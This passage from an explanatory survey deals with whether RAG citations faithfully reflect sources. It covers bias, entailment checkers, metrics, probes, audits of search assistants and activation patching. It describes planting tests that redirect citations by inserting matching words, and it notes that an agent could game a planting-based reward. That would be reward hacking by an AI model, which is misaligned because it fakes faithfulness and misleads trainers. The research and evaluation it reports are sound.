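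Jinadu and colleagues count any change caused by prestige as bias because their prompt asked for the paper that best addressed the question. For that request, the abstract is better evidence than the authors' citation counts. They accept that the same behaviour would be fine if the user had asked for highly cited work. An application could tell the model which qualities of a source matter for the task.

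### Shuffling the order and hiding the names

Shuffling the passages for each question would stop any source from consistently benefiting from an early position, but it wouldn't make a single answer fairer, because some passage still has to come first. It would also discard the information about relevance in the search engine's ranking. That loss may be modest, since Chen and Koudas found that the ranking still predicted citations when they randomised the order, presumably because the model could recognise the better pages from their text. Shuffling consecutive sections of one document could do real harm by separating a sentence from the one that explains it. Shuffling is also unnecessary for a model like Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which showed no position bias.

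Hiding source names removes an influence that instructions only partly reduce. The strongest instruction that Jinadu and colleagues tried, to ignore all prestige signals, lowered the rate of changed recommendations from 44.2% to 31.4%. Mentions of prestige in the models' explanations fell much further, from 31.6% to 7.6%. Some of the remaining changes are probably due to chance, but an explanation that doesn't mention prestige clearly doesn't prove that prestige had no effect. Milder instructions seemed to make the problem slightly worse for the three most capable models.

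When Song and colleagues removed website names and addresses from search results, the gap between favoured and avoided websites narrowed by about 12 points. A model can still identify a source from the text itself. In Chen and Koudas's test, Gemini identified well-known internet providers from descriptions with the names removed 52% to 56% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

Hiding names prevents the model from weighing a government register against an anonymous post. Hiding dates too prevents it from detecting that one version of the handbook has replaced another. A compromise would be to give the model neutral identifiers while it finds the passages that support a claim, and then let software choose among those passages by a stated rule, such as preferring the original document or the latest version. The reader would still see the publisher's name. None of these studies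 tested such a system, and it would not help when the passages contradict each other, because the model would need the names to decide what to write.

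## Classifiers that check answers against the supplied evidence

The lookups described so far confirm only that block1 exists and that a quotation matches its text. A separate check is needed to determine whether the cited passage supports the claim, because that requires comparing what the two texts mean. This check is usually done by another model, which also makes mistakes.

### From an answer to a verdict

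Suppose the handbook assistant writes "You can work from home four days a week, and a manager can approve more" and cites block1. The handbook allows three days. A typical checker would process this answer in five steps:

1. It splits the answer into claims, here "Staff can work from home four days a week" and "A manager can approve extra days".
2. It pairs each claim with evidence, either the cited passage or everything in the prompt.
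3. It scores each pair. The probability of support might be 0.08 for the first claim and 0.97 for the second.
4. It compares each score with a threshold, such as 0.5.
5. If a score is too low, the application flags the claim for the reader, asks the model to revise it or withholds the answer.

The choice in step 2 changes what the check measures. Pairing a claim with its cited passage tests the citation, while pairing it with the whole prompt tests groundedness, which means that every claim in an answer has support somewhere in the supplied evidence. The results can differ widely. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models supported clinical claims with verbatim quotations. The quotations claude-opus-5 attached fully supported 37.1% of its claims. The share rose to 85.1% when a judge model could also search the sections claude-opus-5 had read. Most of the missing evidence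 was in those sections, but a reader with only the quotations could not have verified the claims that depended on it.

### Entailment and AUROC

An entailment classifier, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second. Many also estimate the probability that the first contradicts the second. For example, "Staff may work from home three days a week" entails "Staff may work from home", contradicts "Staff may never work from home", and neither entails nor contradicts "Staff like working from home".

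Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used an open classifier called HallOumi to check Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results. Web pages are often too long for a classifier to read at once, so they cut each cited page into overlapping windows of 1,600 tokens. A sentence passed if HallOumi assigned a probability of at least 0.5 that any one window supported it, and a paragraph or bullet point passed if at least half its factual sentences did. Under these rules, a sentence that combines facts from two distant parts of a page may fail even though the page supports it. A paragraph of two sentences can also pass when one of them has no support.

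Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. If every unsupported claim is paired with every supported claim, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the detector gives the unsupported claim the higher risk score. For example, if three unsupported claims score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two supported claims score 0.5 and 0.1, the detector gets five of the six pairs in the right order, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

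A developer still has to pick a threshold. In this example, flagging every score above 0.55 catches two of the three unsupported claims with no false alarms. Flagging every score above 0.3 catches all three, with one false alarm.

### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* and defined two widely used scores for it with an entailment classifier.

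Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. A sentence scores 1 if its cited passages, joined together, entail it, and 0 if they don't or if it has no citations.

Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentences. A citation counts if its sentence scored 1 for recall and the cited passage either supports the sentence alone or is needed for the cited passages to support it together.

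Here is a three-sentence answer about the handbook (block1) and the expenses policy (block2):

| Sentence | Cited | Recall | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can work from home three days a week, and the company buys a monitor for your home office. | block1, block2 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| A manager can approve extra days. | block1, block2 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| The company also pays for your internet connection. | block2 | 0 | 0 of 1 |

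The first sentence needs both blocks for support, so both citations count. The citation to block2 in the second sentence doesn't count because block2 adds nothing. The third sentence fails because block2 doesn't mention internet connections. Two of the three sentences are supported, so recall is 67%, and three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%.

Other benchmarks use similar names for different rules. *DeepTRACE* (2025) measures citation thoroughness, the number of correct citations in an answer divided by all the correct ones it could have included. In its worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are correct, but ten correct citations were possible, so thoroughness is 4/10. ALCE's recall, by contrast, doesn't penalise an answer for leaving out a second source that supports the same statement. *AstaBench* (2025), which tests research agents, prompts its judge to accept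 a reference with no quoted text if the title suggests that the paper is relevant. Scores from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare.

### What the main kinds of checker achieve

Researchers first trained entailment classifiers on pairs of sentences, which are much shorter than the passages in a RAG prompt. Trained verifiers such as MiniCheck are classifiers built to check claims against documents. MiniCheck was trained on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. A judge is a general language model prompted to assess whether the evidence supports a claim. It needs no special training but usually costs more per claim. In 2026, several companies also released "decision models", which answer typed questions with probabilities instead of generating text.

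LLM-AggreFact compares such checkers on about 29,300 claims from 11 datasets, with labels from people. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. These scores come from Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, and *ThinknCheck* (2026):

| Checker | Kind | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
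| GauntletScore | Three models combined by fixed rules | 79.5% |
| nimble-v4-max | Decision model, 27 billion parameters | 79.5% |
| ThinknCheck-1B | Trained verifier that reasons before answering | 78.1% |
| MiniCheck-7B | Trained verifier | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judge | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 75.9% |

The first two scores date from November 2026, when nimble-v4-max led the published leaderboard. Both systems are only about two points ahead of MiniCheck-7B. The two judges in the table are old models, but Hobbs and Hinson, whose company makes GauntletScore, also tested an unnamed frontier model on a sample of 2,992 claims. It scored 79.6% and GauntletScore scored 80.0%, which is not a significant difference.

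Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. GauntletScore and the six leading published systems all score between 59% and 61% on its ExpertQA dataset, but between 88% and 92% on its REVEAL dataset. Since all seven do so badly on ExpertQA, some of its labels are probably wrong or debatable.

A good average also doesn't guarantee good results on new material. MiniCheck-7B did no better than guessing on scientific claims from the SciFact dataset, according to *ThinknCheck*. *PremiseCheck* (2026) used the same model to look for factual errors in peer reviews, and its AUROC was only 0.595 when it compared whole comments with the paper. The full PremiseCheck system reached only 0.630, so the task is hard.

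Judge models also disagree with one another. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), two of them assessed the same 4,649 citations to real biomedical papers and trial records. One marked 15.9% of the citations as not supporting the claim, and the other marked 10.6%.

### Reading the hidden states of a second model

RAGTruth is a dataset of nearly 18,000 answers from six language models, in which people marked every unsupported passage. Some detectors learn from these marks. LettuceDetect, for instance, reads the context and the answer and predicts which words in the answer lack support.

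Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, use the same training data in a different way. They give the context, the question and the finished answer to a second language model, the observer, which didn't write the answer. The observer generates nothing. Software reads its hidden states and turns them into a probability:

```
h = average hidden state over the answer's tokens, at a middle layer
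x = h after standardising and reducing it to 512 numbers
P(unsupported) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(w·x + b)))
```

Training on 15,090 labelled answers sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The new probe needs only the text, so it can check answers from closed models. Earlier probes couldn't do this because they used the internals of the model that wrote the answer.

Rathmayr and colleagues tested several detectors on the same 2,700 answers. F1, calculated here at a threshold of 0.5, combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unsupported answers caught. The times were measured on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

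| Detector | AUROC | F1 | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (770 million parameters) | 0.663 | 0.577 | not comparable |
| Judge (Qwen2.5 3B) | 0.661 | 0.239 | not comparable |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Grounding Probe (Qwen2.5 3B) | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Grounding Probe (Qwen2.5 14B) | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
| Weighted average of 14B probe and LettuceDetect | 0.924 | 0.820 | at least 198 ms |

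For all four observers, asking the model directly whether the answer was unsupported gave an AUROC at least 0.166 lower than using a probe to read the same model's hidden states. The hidden states evidently contain more information about support than the model's yes-or-no answer. But Rathmayr and colleagues wrote only one prompt for the judges, and one judge did worse than guessing with it. The largest observer had 14 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that probes beat the best current judges.

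The probes and LettuceDetect also had an advantage over MiniCheck because they had trained on other answers from RAGTruth. On a second dataset, HaluEval, the probes did well on question answering (0.837 to 0.943) but much worse on summaries (0.643 to 0.704).

The pooled scores also overstate how well every detector works. The six models that wrote the answers went wrong at rates ranging from 9.3% of answers for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral 7B, so a detector can score higher just by recognising the weaker models. Scoring the larger probe on each model's answers separately and averaging the results lowers its score from 0.894 to 0.857. Answer length alone scores 0.664, the same as MiniCheck. The probe uses more than length, since it still scores 0.881 when compared only on answers of similar length.

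A Grounding Probe gives one score for a whole answer, so a reader can't use it to find which citation is bad. It reads the hidden states of the observer model, not the model that wrote the answer, so it can't show whether the writing model took "Berlin" from block1 or from memory. Some other detectors compare how likely the answer is with and without the context, which is closer to testing whether the context influenced the answer.

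### Predicting whether the sources can answer the question

In *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025) use "groundedness" differently, to mean that a document contains enough information to answer a question. Their classifier predicts this from the question and document alone, before the language model writes an answer. If it predicts that the information is insufficient, the application can search again or decline, which saves the compute needed to generate an answer.

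They fine-tuned encoders, fairly small models that classify text instead of generating it, and compared them with language models:

| Model | SQuAD v2.0 (Wikipedia) | NewsQA (news) | TREC-COVID (biomedical) | Touché (arguments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 90.2% | 88.5% | 75.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 91.1% | 92.3% | 75.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 95.5% | 98.1% | 76.1% | 84.9% |

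RoBERTa-large has 355 million parameters and comes close to the fine-tuned Llama on two of the four datasets. GPT-4o is clearly better on the first two, with less than half as many errors on SQuAD and about a sixth as many on NewsQA. Abbes and colleagues claim savings of up to 1,000 times in inference cost. Their own compute figures show RoBERTa-large using about 15 times less than Llama 8B, and the smallest encoders about 50 times less. (They list no compute for GPT-4o.)

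This check can't replace a check of the finished answer. If an employee asks how many days staff may work from home, the question passes because the handbook contains the answer, but the model can still wrongly write "four days". Abbes and colleagues tested only single documents, so their results don't cover questions that need several. The method also doesn't detect contradictions within a document.

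### Errors that checkers make

Wrong numbers can be hard to catch because the rest of the sentence may still match the source. Changing three days to four in the handbook sentence alters only one word, so a checker that relies heavily on shared wording may accept it. GauntletScore has a separate rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. Such a rule has to allow for numbers that were calculated from the source, such as the novelist's age, or converted to other units.

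A checker that scores each passage alone will reject claims that need several passages for support. In the three-sentence answer above, for example, neither block supports the whole first sentence. ALCE avoids this problem by joining the cited passages. *InFi-Check* (2026) explains that FactCG, another trained verifier, addresses it with training examples that require combining facts from different parts of a document.

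Splitting the sentence into two claims would also work here, but splitting creates errors of its own. "Sales fell because prices rose" becomes "Sales fell" and "Prices rose". A source may support both without supporting the "because". Models seem to find this kind of error hard to identify. *InFi-Check* reports a test in which GPT-4o had to name the type of error in faulty summaries. It correctly named 50% of the errors in names and other entities, but none of the errors in links between statements. Naming an error is harder than noticing one, so the test probably understates what GPT-4o can detect. GauntletScore guards against lost links by also having two models check the whole claim, and it does not confirm a claim that both rate as doubtful.

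Splitting can also lose claims. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used a language model to split overviews into claims, then had people review 1,379 of those claims. Only 24 were badly formed, half of them because they made no sense on their own. But the model had left out 273 other facts, about one in six, so the checker never tested them.

A checker can correctly report that a true statement has no support. Xu and colleagues found an overview that named AXS as a seller of Coachella festival tickets, which is easy to confirm elsewhere but which no cited page mentioned. They also found that fewer than half the claims about weather and climate matched their sources, mainly because forecast pages had changed before the researchers saved them.

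An application should therefore treat a missing fact differently from a contradicted one, because a contradiction is a good reason to withhold a claim, while a missing fact may only need another search. In Xu and colleagues' audit, the cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of claims, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with one another on 1.4%.

Support doesn't guarantee truth either, since a source can be wrong. Agnoli and colleagues found a correlation of 0.01 between the overviews' support rates and their scores for accuracy and completeness, which were based on criteria written by physicians.

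### Why most flags can be wrong

A checker that performs well on a benchmark can still produce mostly false alarms when few claims are unsupported. Hobbs and Hinson report that two of the models inside GauntletScore, used alone, each accept about 89% of supported claims and catch about 67% of unsupported ones. Suppose such a checker reads 1,000 claims, of which 10% are unsupported:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
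|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| Supported | 99 | 801 | 900 |
| Total | 166 | 834 | 1,000 |

Only 67 of the 166 flags are right, a precision of 40%. The same checker's precision would be 86% if half the claims were unsupported, and 11% if only 2% were. The check is still useful in the example, because only 4% of the claims it didn't flag are unsupported, compared with 10% of all claims. But people who find that most flags are wrong may stop reading them.

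The Grounding Probe also scores lower on answers that less often contain something unsupported. Its F1 is 0.763 on the full test set, where 35% of answers do, but only about 0.40 on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, where around 10% do. A developer should therefore set the classifier's threshold using a labelled sample of the application's own answers.

GauntletScore reduces false alarms by counting evidence against a claim only when two models agree. Compared with its strictest model alone, it accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims and caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. These changes nearly cancel out in balanced accuracy. But if 100 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, there would be about 24 fewer false alarms and two more missed errors, which is a good trade for most applications.

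### How often search assistants' citations hold up

In the best-known early audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check answers from four search engines and found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences. The study counted sentences both with and without citations, as ALCE's recall does, although *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes the figure as a share of cited statements.

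The newest sound audit is by Agnoli and colleagues, who sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. HallOumi judged that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could check. To see how reliable this was, two people judged 100 statements. HallOumi accepted 51 of the 67 that the people considered supported (a sensitivity of 76.1%) and rejected 30 of the other 33 (a specificity of 90.9%). It was too strict, so the researchers corrected the estimate:

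```
corrected = (observed + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)
          = (0.471 + 0.909 - 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 - 1)
          = 56.7%
```

The 95% interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction is based on only 100 statements. The overviews also contained 4,996 factual statements with no citation. Counting these as unsupported, as the 2023 study did, would lower the estimate to about 40%. The two studies covered different questions and products, so this doesn't show that search assistants have got worse.

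Xu and colleagues got a far more favourable result in March and April 2026, finding 11.0% of 98,020 claims in AI Overviews unsupported. They used trending searches on many subjects, which Agnoli and colleagues suggest were simpler. Agnoli and colleagues also point out that the two teams used different checkers. Subject matter can't explain the gap, because Xu and colleagues found 94.8% of health claims supported. Question length probably explains little of it, since the rate in the health audit rose only from 47.1% to 49.9% for questions of up to 44 words.

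A more likely reason is how the two teams paired claims with evidence. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview, while Agnoli and colleagues accepted it only from the pages cited for the statement being checked. The lower figure is therefore more relevant to a reader who clicks the link beside a claim.

The 11.0% figure could also be too high or too low. The researchers didn't collect social media pages, which may have supported some of the claims. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the rate would fall to about 5%. But people rechecked only 20 of the claims that the checker had marked as clearly supported. Those claims make up 85% of all claims, so even a small error rate among them would noticeably raise the overall rate.

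Published figures also vary because some are shares of claims and others are shares of whole answers. In Xu and colleagues' audit, 89% of claims had support, but only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim. An audit by Oumi, the AI company that makes HallOumi, may reflect a similar level of support, although its results sound much worse. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that linked pages failed to fully support 56% of correct answers after Google's switch to Gemini 3, up from 37% with Gemini 2. In Xu and colleagues' data, 58% of overviews had at least one claim without support. Similarly, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 50% to 90% of the responses from seven models lacked full support, as did about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search.

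An automated audit can also be wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew its earlier finding that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers pointed to nonexistent references, after a reader's question exposed errors in the software. That audit tested only whether references existed.

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, and also tested models from the same companies directly. Depending on the assistant and the setting, 30% to 46% of all claims had support from the citation right after them. Others had support from a citation elsewhere in the answer or from a page the search returned but the answer didn't cite. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any page the researchers could check. These are shares of all claims, including those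 with no citation, so they aren't directly comparable with the 56.7% for cited health statements.

Amani and colleagues write that some claims "rely on uncited search results" and worry that the assistants use pages without crediting them. But their test compares only the texts, so it can't show that an assistant used those pages.

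## Whether citations follow matching words instead of the source used

Researchers have changed the sources and rerun the model to learn more about which source it used. If the answer stays the same but the citation moves to a passage that doesn't really support the answer, the citation must depend on something other than where the answer came from.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues designed a test of whether a model cites passages merely because they contain the right words. It has four steps:

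1. The model answers a question from a set of passages, and the researchers record a claim and the passage cited for it.
2. They copy a few words of the claim to the end of a different passage.
3. They ask the same question again with the altered passage in the prompt.
4. They check whether the model now cites the altered passage for the same claim.

With the staff handbook and the expenses policy, the altered prompt might contain this:

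```
block1: Staff may work from home three days a week.
block2: The company buys one monitor for each home office.
        three days a week
```

Block2 still contains no rule about working from home. If the model cited block1 for that rule before the change and cites block2 afterwards, the added words caused the switch.

The team ran the test on Command R+, the Cohere model with a public prompt template, using Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions that Wikipedia pages answer. Each prompt contained five passages of about 100 tokens. The planted phrases were mostly two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and went into three kinds of document:

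| Where the phrase went | Questions | Reruns that cited the document |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| A relevant document that the answer hadn't cited | 702 | 57% |
| A document that the answer had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The model repeated the planted phrase in 63% to 70% of reruns, and the percentages in the table cover only those reruns. For example, the 12% is 116 out of 936.

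The matching words seldom led to a citation in random documents. They did so far more often in documents that Command R+ had already classified as relevant to the question, so a passage's topic evidently matters as well as its wording.

### What the 57% counts

The 57% that Wallat and colleagues report is a share of reruns with a relevant document altered to attract a citation, not a share of the citations that Command R+ writes in normal use. Their test therefore doesn't show, as their abstract states, that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, meaning that the cited document did not both support the claim and help to cause it. Abbas and colleagues, who instead replaced facts in the evidence, also describe the upper end of the range as coming from an adversarial condition.

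The count also doesn't distinguish between a citation that moved and one that the model added. Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase. In one of the paper's examples, the model cites two documents for the word "novel" and three for the book's title. A rerun could therefore cite both the original source and the altered document and still count towards the 57%.

Some of the phrases were also poor tests of support. If the cited phrase is just "Emperor penguin", a document with those two words at the end contains everything the citation covers. Another phrase in the paper, "The Choice", is a book title taken from the question, so no document needs to support it.

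Most importantly, the test can't show that the answer came from memory. Command R+ writes a plain answer before the version with citations, so it could take the answer from block1 and then cite block2 because the words match. The citation would be wrong, but the answer would still have come from a document. Post-rationalisation, as Wallat and colleagues define it, includes answering without relying on the passages, which the planting test doesn't measure.

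Wallat and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They assume that the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer and note that checking this would require examining the model's internal states. They also call for better control conditions.

### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control in which they planted nothing. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and a prompt that required exactly one citation at the end of each sentence. The model therefore can't cite the altered passage without replacing the original citation.

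One of Khan and Bhuyan's questions was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, from the Wikipedia article about the actor. Khan and Bhuyan then copied the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

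They chose the planted words by a mechanical rule, taking the four consecutive words of the claim with the most characters. To score a rerun, they found the sentence that best matched the original claim and checked whether it cited the altered passage. The measure subtracts the citations that the passage would have received anyway:

```
attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted)
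                  - P(model cites the passage | nothing planted)
```

On Natural Questions, the model cited the altered passage for 52 of 371 claims when the words were planted and for none when they were not, so the rate attributable to the planted words was 14.0%.

For a retrieved passage that the original answer didn't cite, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the four added words restores the original prompt, and because the model always picked the most likely next token, the same prompt produces the same answer. Khan and Bhuyan had selected the passage because that answer didn't cite it. (A few answers that repeated a sentence were exceptions.) This reasoning would fail for a system whose answers vary randomly, like the one Selvam and Ghosh tested, so testing such a system requires actually running the control.

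If the altered passage is one that the answer already cited for another sentence, and a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the control rate without planted words is 100%, again because of how the researchers selected the passage. With the words planted, the rate fell to between 79% and 90%, which could be mistaken for strong evidence of post-rationalisation if reported without the control. Wallat and colleagues describe checking for a citation to the same phrase, so their 55% probably doesn't have this flaw. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the claim itself, the control rate dropped to almost zero, and planting the words raised the citation rate.

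When the researchers replaced an uncited passage with one retrieved for a different question, they did separate control runs without planted words. In those runs, the four models cited the unrelated passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

These are the attributable rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, counting only citations for the claim itself:

| Dataset | Retrieved but uncited passage | Unrelated passage | Passage cited for another sentence |
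|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 9.1% | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia questions) | 14.8% | 7.6% | 19.7% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 2.1% | 10.6% |

The last column is based on 623 claims for RAGTruth but only 61 to 123 for each of the other datasets. Khan and Bhuyan's main result is the rates for retrieved but uncited passages, which they summarise as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That is about right for two of the three Wikipedia datasets, but the rate on QAMPARI is one in eleven. The summary also has the same problem as the 57% figure, because the citations come from altered prompts.

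The control compares a prompt with four added words to an unchanged prompt, so it can't separate the effect of *matching* words from the effect of *any* added words. Some passages lost their citations after the matching words were added, which suggests that even a small edit can disturb an answer. A better control would add four irrelevant words to the same passage.

The results for unrelated passages are more convincing on this point. Both versions of that prompt contain the unrelated passage, but the model almost never cited it without the planted words. The 10.8% rate on Natural Questions is therefore unlikely to come from random disturbance and probably comes from the matching words.

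Command R+ cited the altered document 57% of the time, against 14.0% for Qwen on the same kind of question. Part of the difference comes from the counting, because Khan and Bhuyan included reruns of Qwen in which the planted words didn't reappear. In controls with nothing planted, the words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers. If the same was true after planting, leaving out the other answers would raise Qwen's 14.0% to 23% at most, so the counting can't explain the whole difference. Qwen's limit of one citation per sentence probably explains more, since Command R+ could cite another document without dropping one. The models and the way the passages were chosen also differ, so the two numbers don't show that Qwen cites more faithfully.

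### Obedience to the prompt

The main objection to both studies is that the altered passage does contain the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan told the model to answer using only the numbered passages and to end each sentence with a citation, but they didn't explain what a citation should mean. A model that cites a passage containing the words in its answer could therefore be following these instructions. They raise this objection themselves and suggest checking a sample of cases by hand, which they haven't done.

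Khan and Bhuyan's own example gives the objection some force. The altered passage is about a Batman episode with the Joker in it, and it now ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", which a charitable reader could complete. They write that the altered passage shares only the planted words with the claim, but this can't be true in general, because the search retrieved these passages for sharing words with the question. For 37% of the Natural Questions items, all five passages came from the same document. In those cases, the planted words appeared in another part of an article on the right subject, where they would make more sense than in the handbook example.

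Whether the altered passage supports the claim depends on how strict the test is. In Worledge and colleagues' terms, the passage corroborates the four copied words, "Heath Ledger plays the", under a test that requires identical wording. It doesn't corroborate the whole claim under a test of logical implication, because those words don't imply that he plays the Joker.

The objection is weaker for unrelated passages, which offer little context that could complete the fragment. It also doesn't justify citing the cartoon summary, since Passage 1 was still available and stated the fact in full. A model that switches to the summary gives the reader much worse evidence, even if it has broken no rule. The results suggest that a few copied words can sometimes redirect a citation while the claim stays much the same. They don't establish that the citation is unfaithful, because neither study measured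 which passage the model drew on in the rerun.

To help separate the two explanations, the researchers could plant the words in a sentence with a different meaning, such as "Heath Ledger plays the piano". If the citation still moved, obedience would be a poor explanation, since the passage would clearly be about something else. They could also ask the model to cite the passage that best supports its answer and see whether the citation moved less often.

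### Training on correct answers

Many search agents now learn through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Such training might also improve citations, because an agent that relies on its evidence should answer better. Khan and Bhuyan tested this with three agents that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the original model as a baseline.

The three agents' rewards differ slightly, but none depends on whether a sentence cites the passage it came from. *Search-R1* (2025) describes a simple outcome-based reward, while *ReSearch* (2025) rewards both overlap with a reference answer and correct output format. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R-Search*, added a reward for evidence. Their agent copies out the relevant evidence, a model from another family tries to answer the question from it, and the agent earns more if that model's answer is right, so Khan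 and Bhuyan's phrase "answer-only rewards" doesn't quite fit R-Search.

To keep the evidence the same, Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' own searches and gave every model the same five passages and the same prompt. These are the attributable rates for retrieved but uncited passages:

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
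| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was detectably better than the original model. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, but only the difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. In two further checks, one with unrelated passages and one with a looser way of counting citations, none of its differences was significant. R-Search was the only agent with a reward for evidence and the only one with a measurable decline, but this single result could have many causes.

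The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, which is a coarse test for rates this low. On Natural Questions, a seven-point drop would halve the original rate, and on RAGTruth it would be impossible because the original rate is only 2.9%. The 95% intervals are more informative. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the interval runs from a drop of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2, so a substantial improvement remains possible. On RAGTruth, the interval for the same agent excludes a drop of more than half a point. The data rule out a large benefit from this kind of training, but they don't justify the claim in the paper's abstract that rewarding correct answers "buys nothing in citation faithfulness".

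The agents had also learned to search over several turns, but here they had to answer at once from passages they hadn't chosen. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The test covers only the questions each model answered in the required format, so the claims tested differed slightly between models. Because the study didn't include a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, it can't isolate the effect of the reward.

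Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to the reward, so that an agent loses credit when its citation follows the planted words. Results from a related method suggest that rewards for faithfulness can work. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes an agent rewarded directly for reasoning that agrees with the information it retrieved. On general questions, it scored 0.853 for this agreement, compared with 0.734 for Search-R1, and its answers also improved on most datasets. This score measures reasoning, not citations.

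A reward based on planting would be easier to exploit. Khan and Bhuyan always put the words at the end of a passage, so an agent could learn to ignore loose fragments there without getting any better at citing the passages it uses. Its score on the planting test would then improve only because it had been trained on the same pattern. A trainer would need to vary where the words go and evaluate the agent with a different kind of test.

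### Tracing the citation inside a model

Planting shows that matching words can change which source a model cites. Van Dort and Heuss looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using activation patching. This method copies an activation, one of the intermediate results a model computes on the way to its next token, from one run into another to see what changes.

The experiment used two prompts for each question. One contained a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The other contained a sentence with the same structure about something else, such as another country's capital. After writing "Kampala", the model should write an opening bracket to start a citation if the document is relevant, and a full stop if it is not.

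The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Van Dort and Heuss subtracted the score of the full stop from the score of the bracket, which gives a difference *D* that is high when the model is about to cite. They then calculated how much of the gap between the two runs a patch closes:

```
              D(patched run) - D(irrelevant document)
score  =  ------------------------------------------------
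          D(relevant document) - D(irrelevant document)
```

Suppose *D* is 4 with the relevant document and -2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one activation from the relevant run into the irrelevant run raises *D* from -2 to 1, the score is 3/6, or 0.5, which means the activation restores half of the difference. Copying in the opposite direction shows how much the model's tendency to cite depends on the activation.

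The process they found begins with the name "Uganda", which occurs in both the relevant document and the question. An early layer of the model adds information to its representation of the name in the document, and this information then reaches the "Uganda" in the question. Although the question has the same text in both runs, replacing the activation at that one word was enough to restore or break the citation. The model's state at that word apparently records that the same name occurred in the document.

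Many components in the middle layers then contribute, including attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Damaging one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring one head usually recovered only 10% to 30%. Citing therefore seems to require several conditions at once.

The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences, which is van Dort and Heuss's main evidence that citing doesn't depend on where the answer came from. But they also report that signals from earlier layers come together at the answer token shortly before the bracket, and that a correct answer there is necessary but not sufficient for a citation. So the answer token matters, but less than one would expect if the model cited a document because the answer came from it.

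The document pairs also leave open whether the model favors matching names over support for the answer. The relevant document always contained both the name from the question and the answer, while the irrelevant one was about something else, so matching names is a good way to tell them apart. Showing that the model favors names over support would require a document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital. The planting test comes closer to this case because it adds matching words without adding a full statement of the fact, so the two kinds of experiment complement each other.

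### Strengthening the citation components

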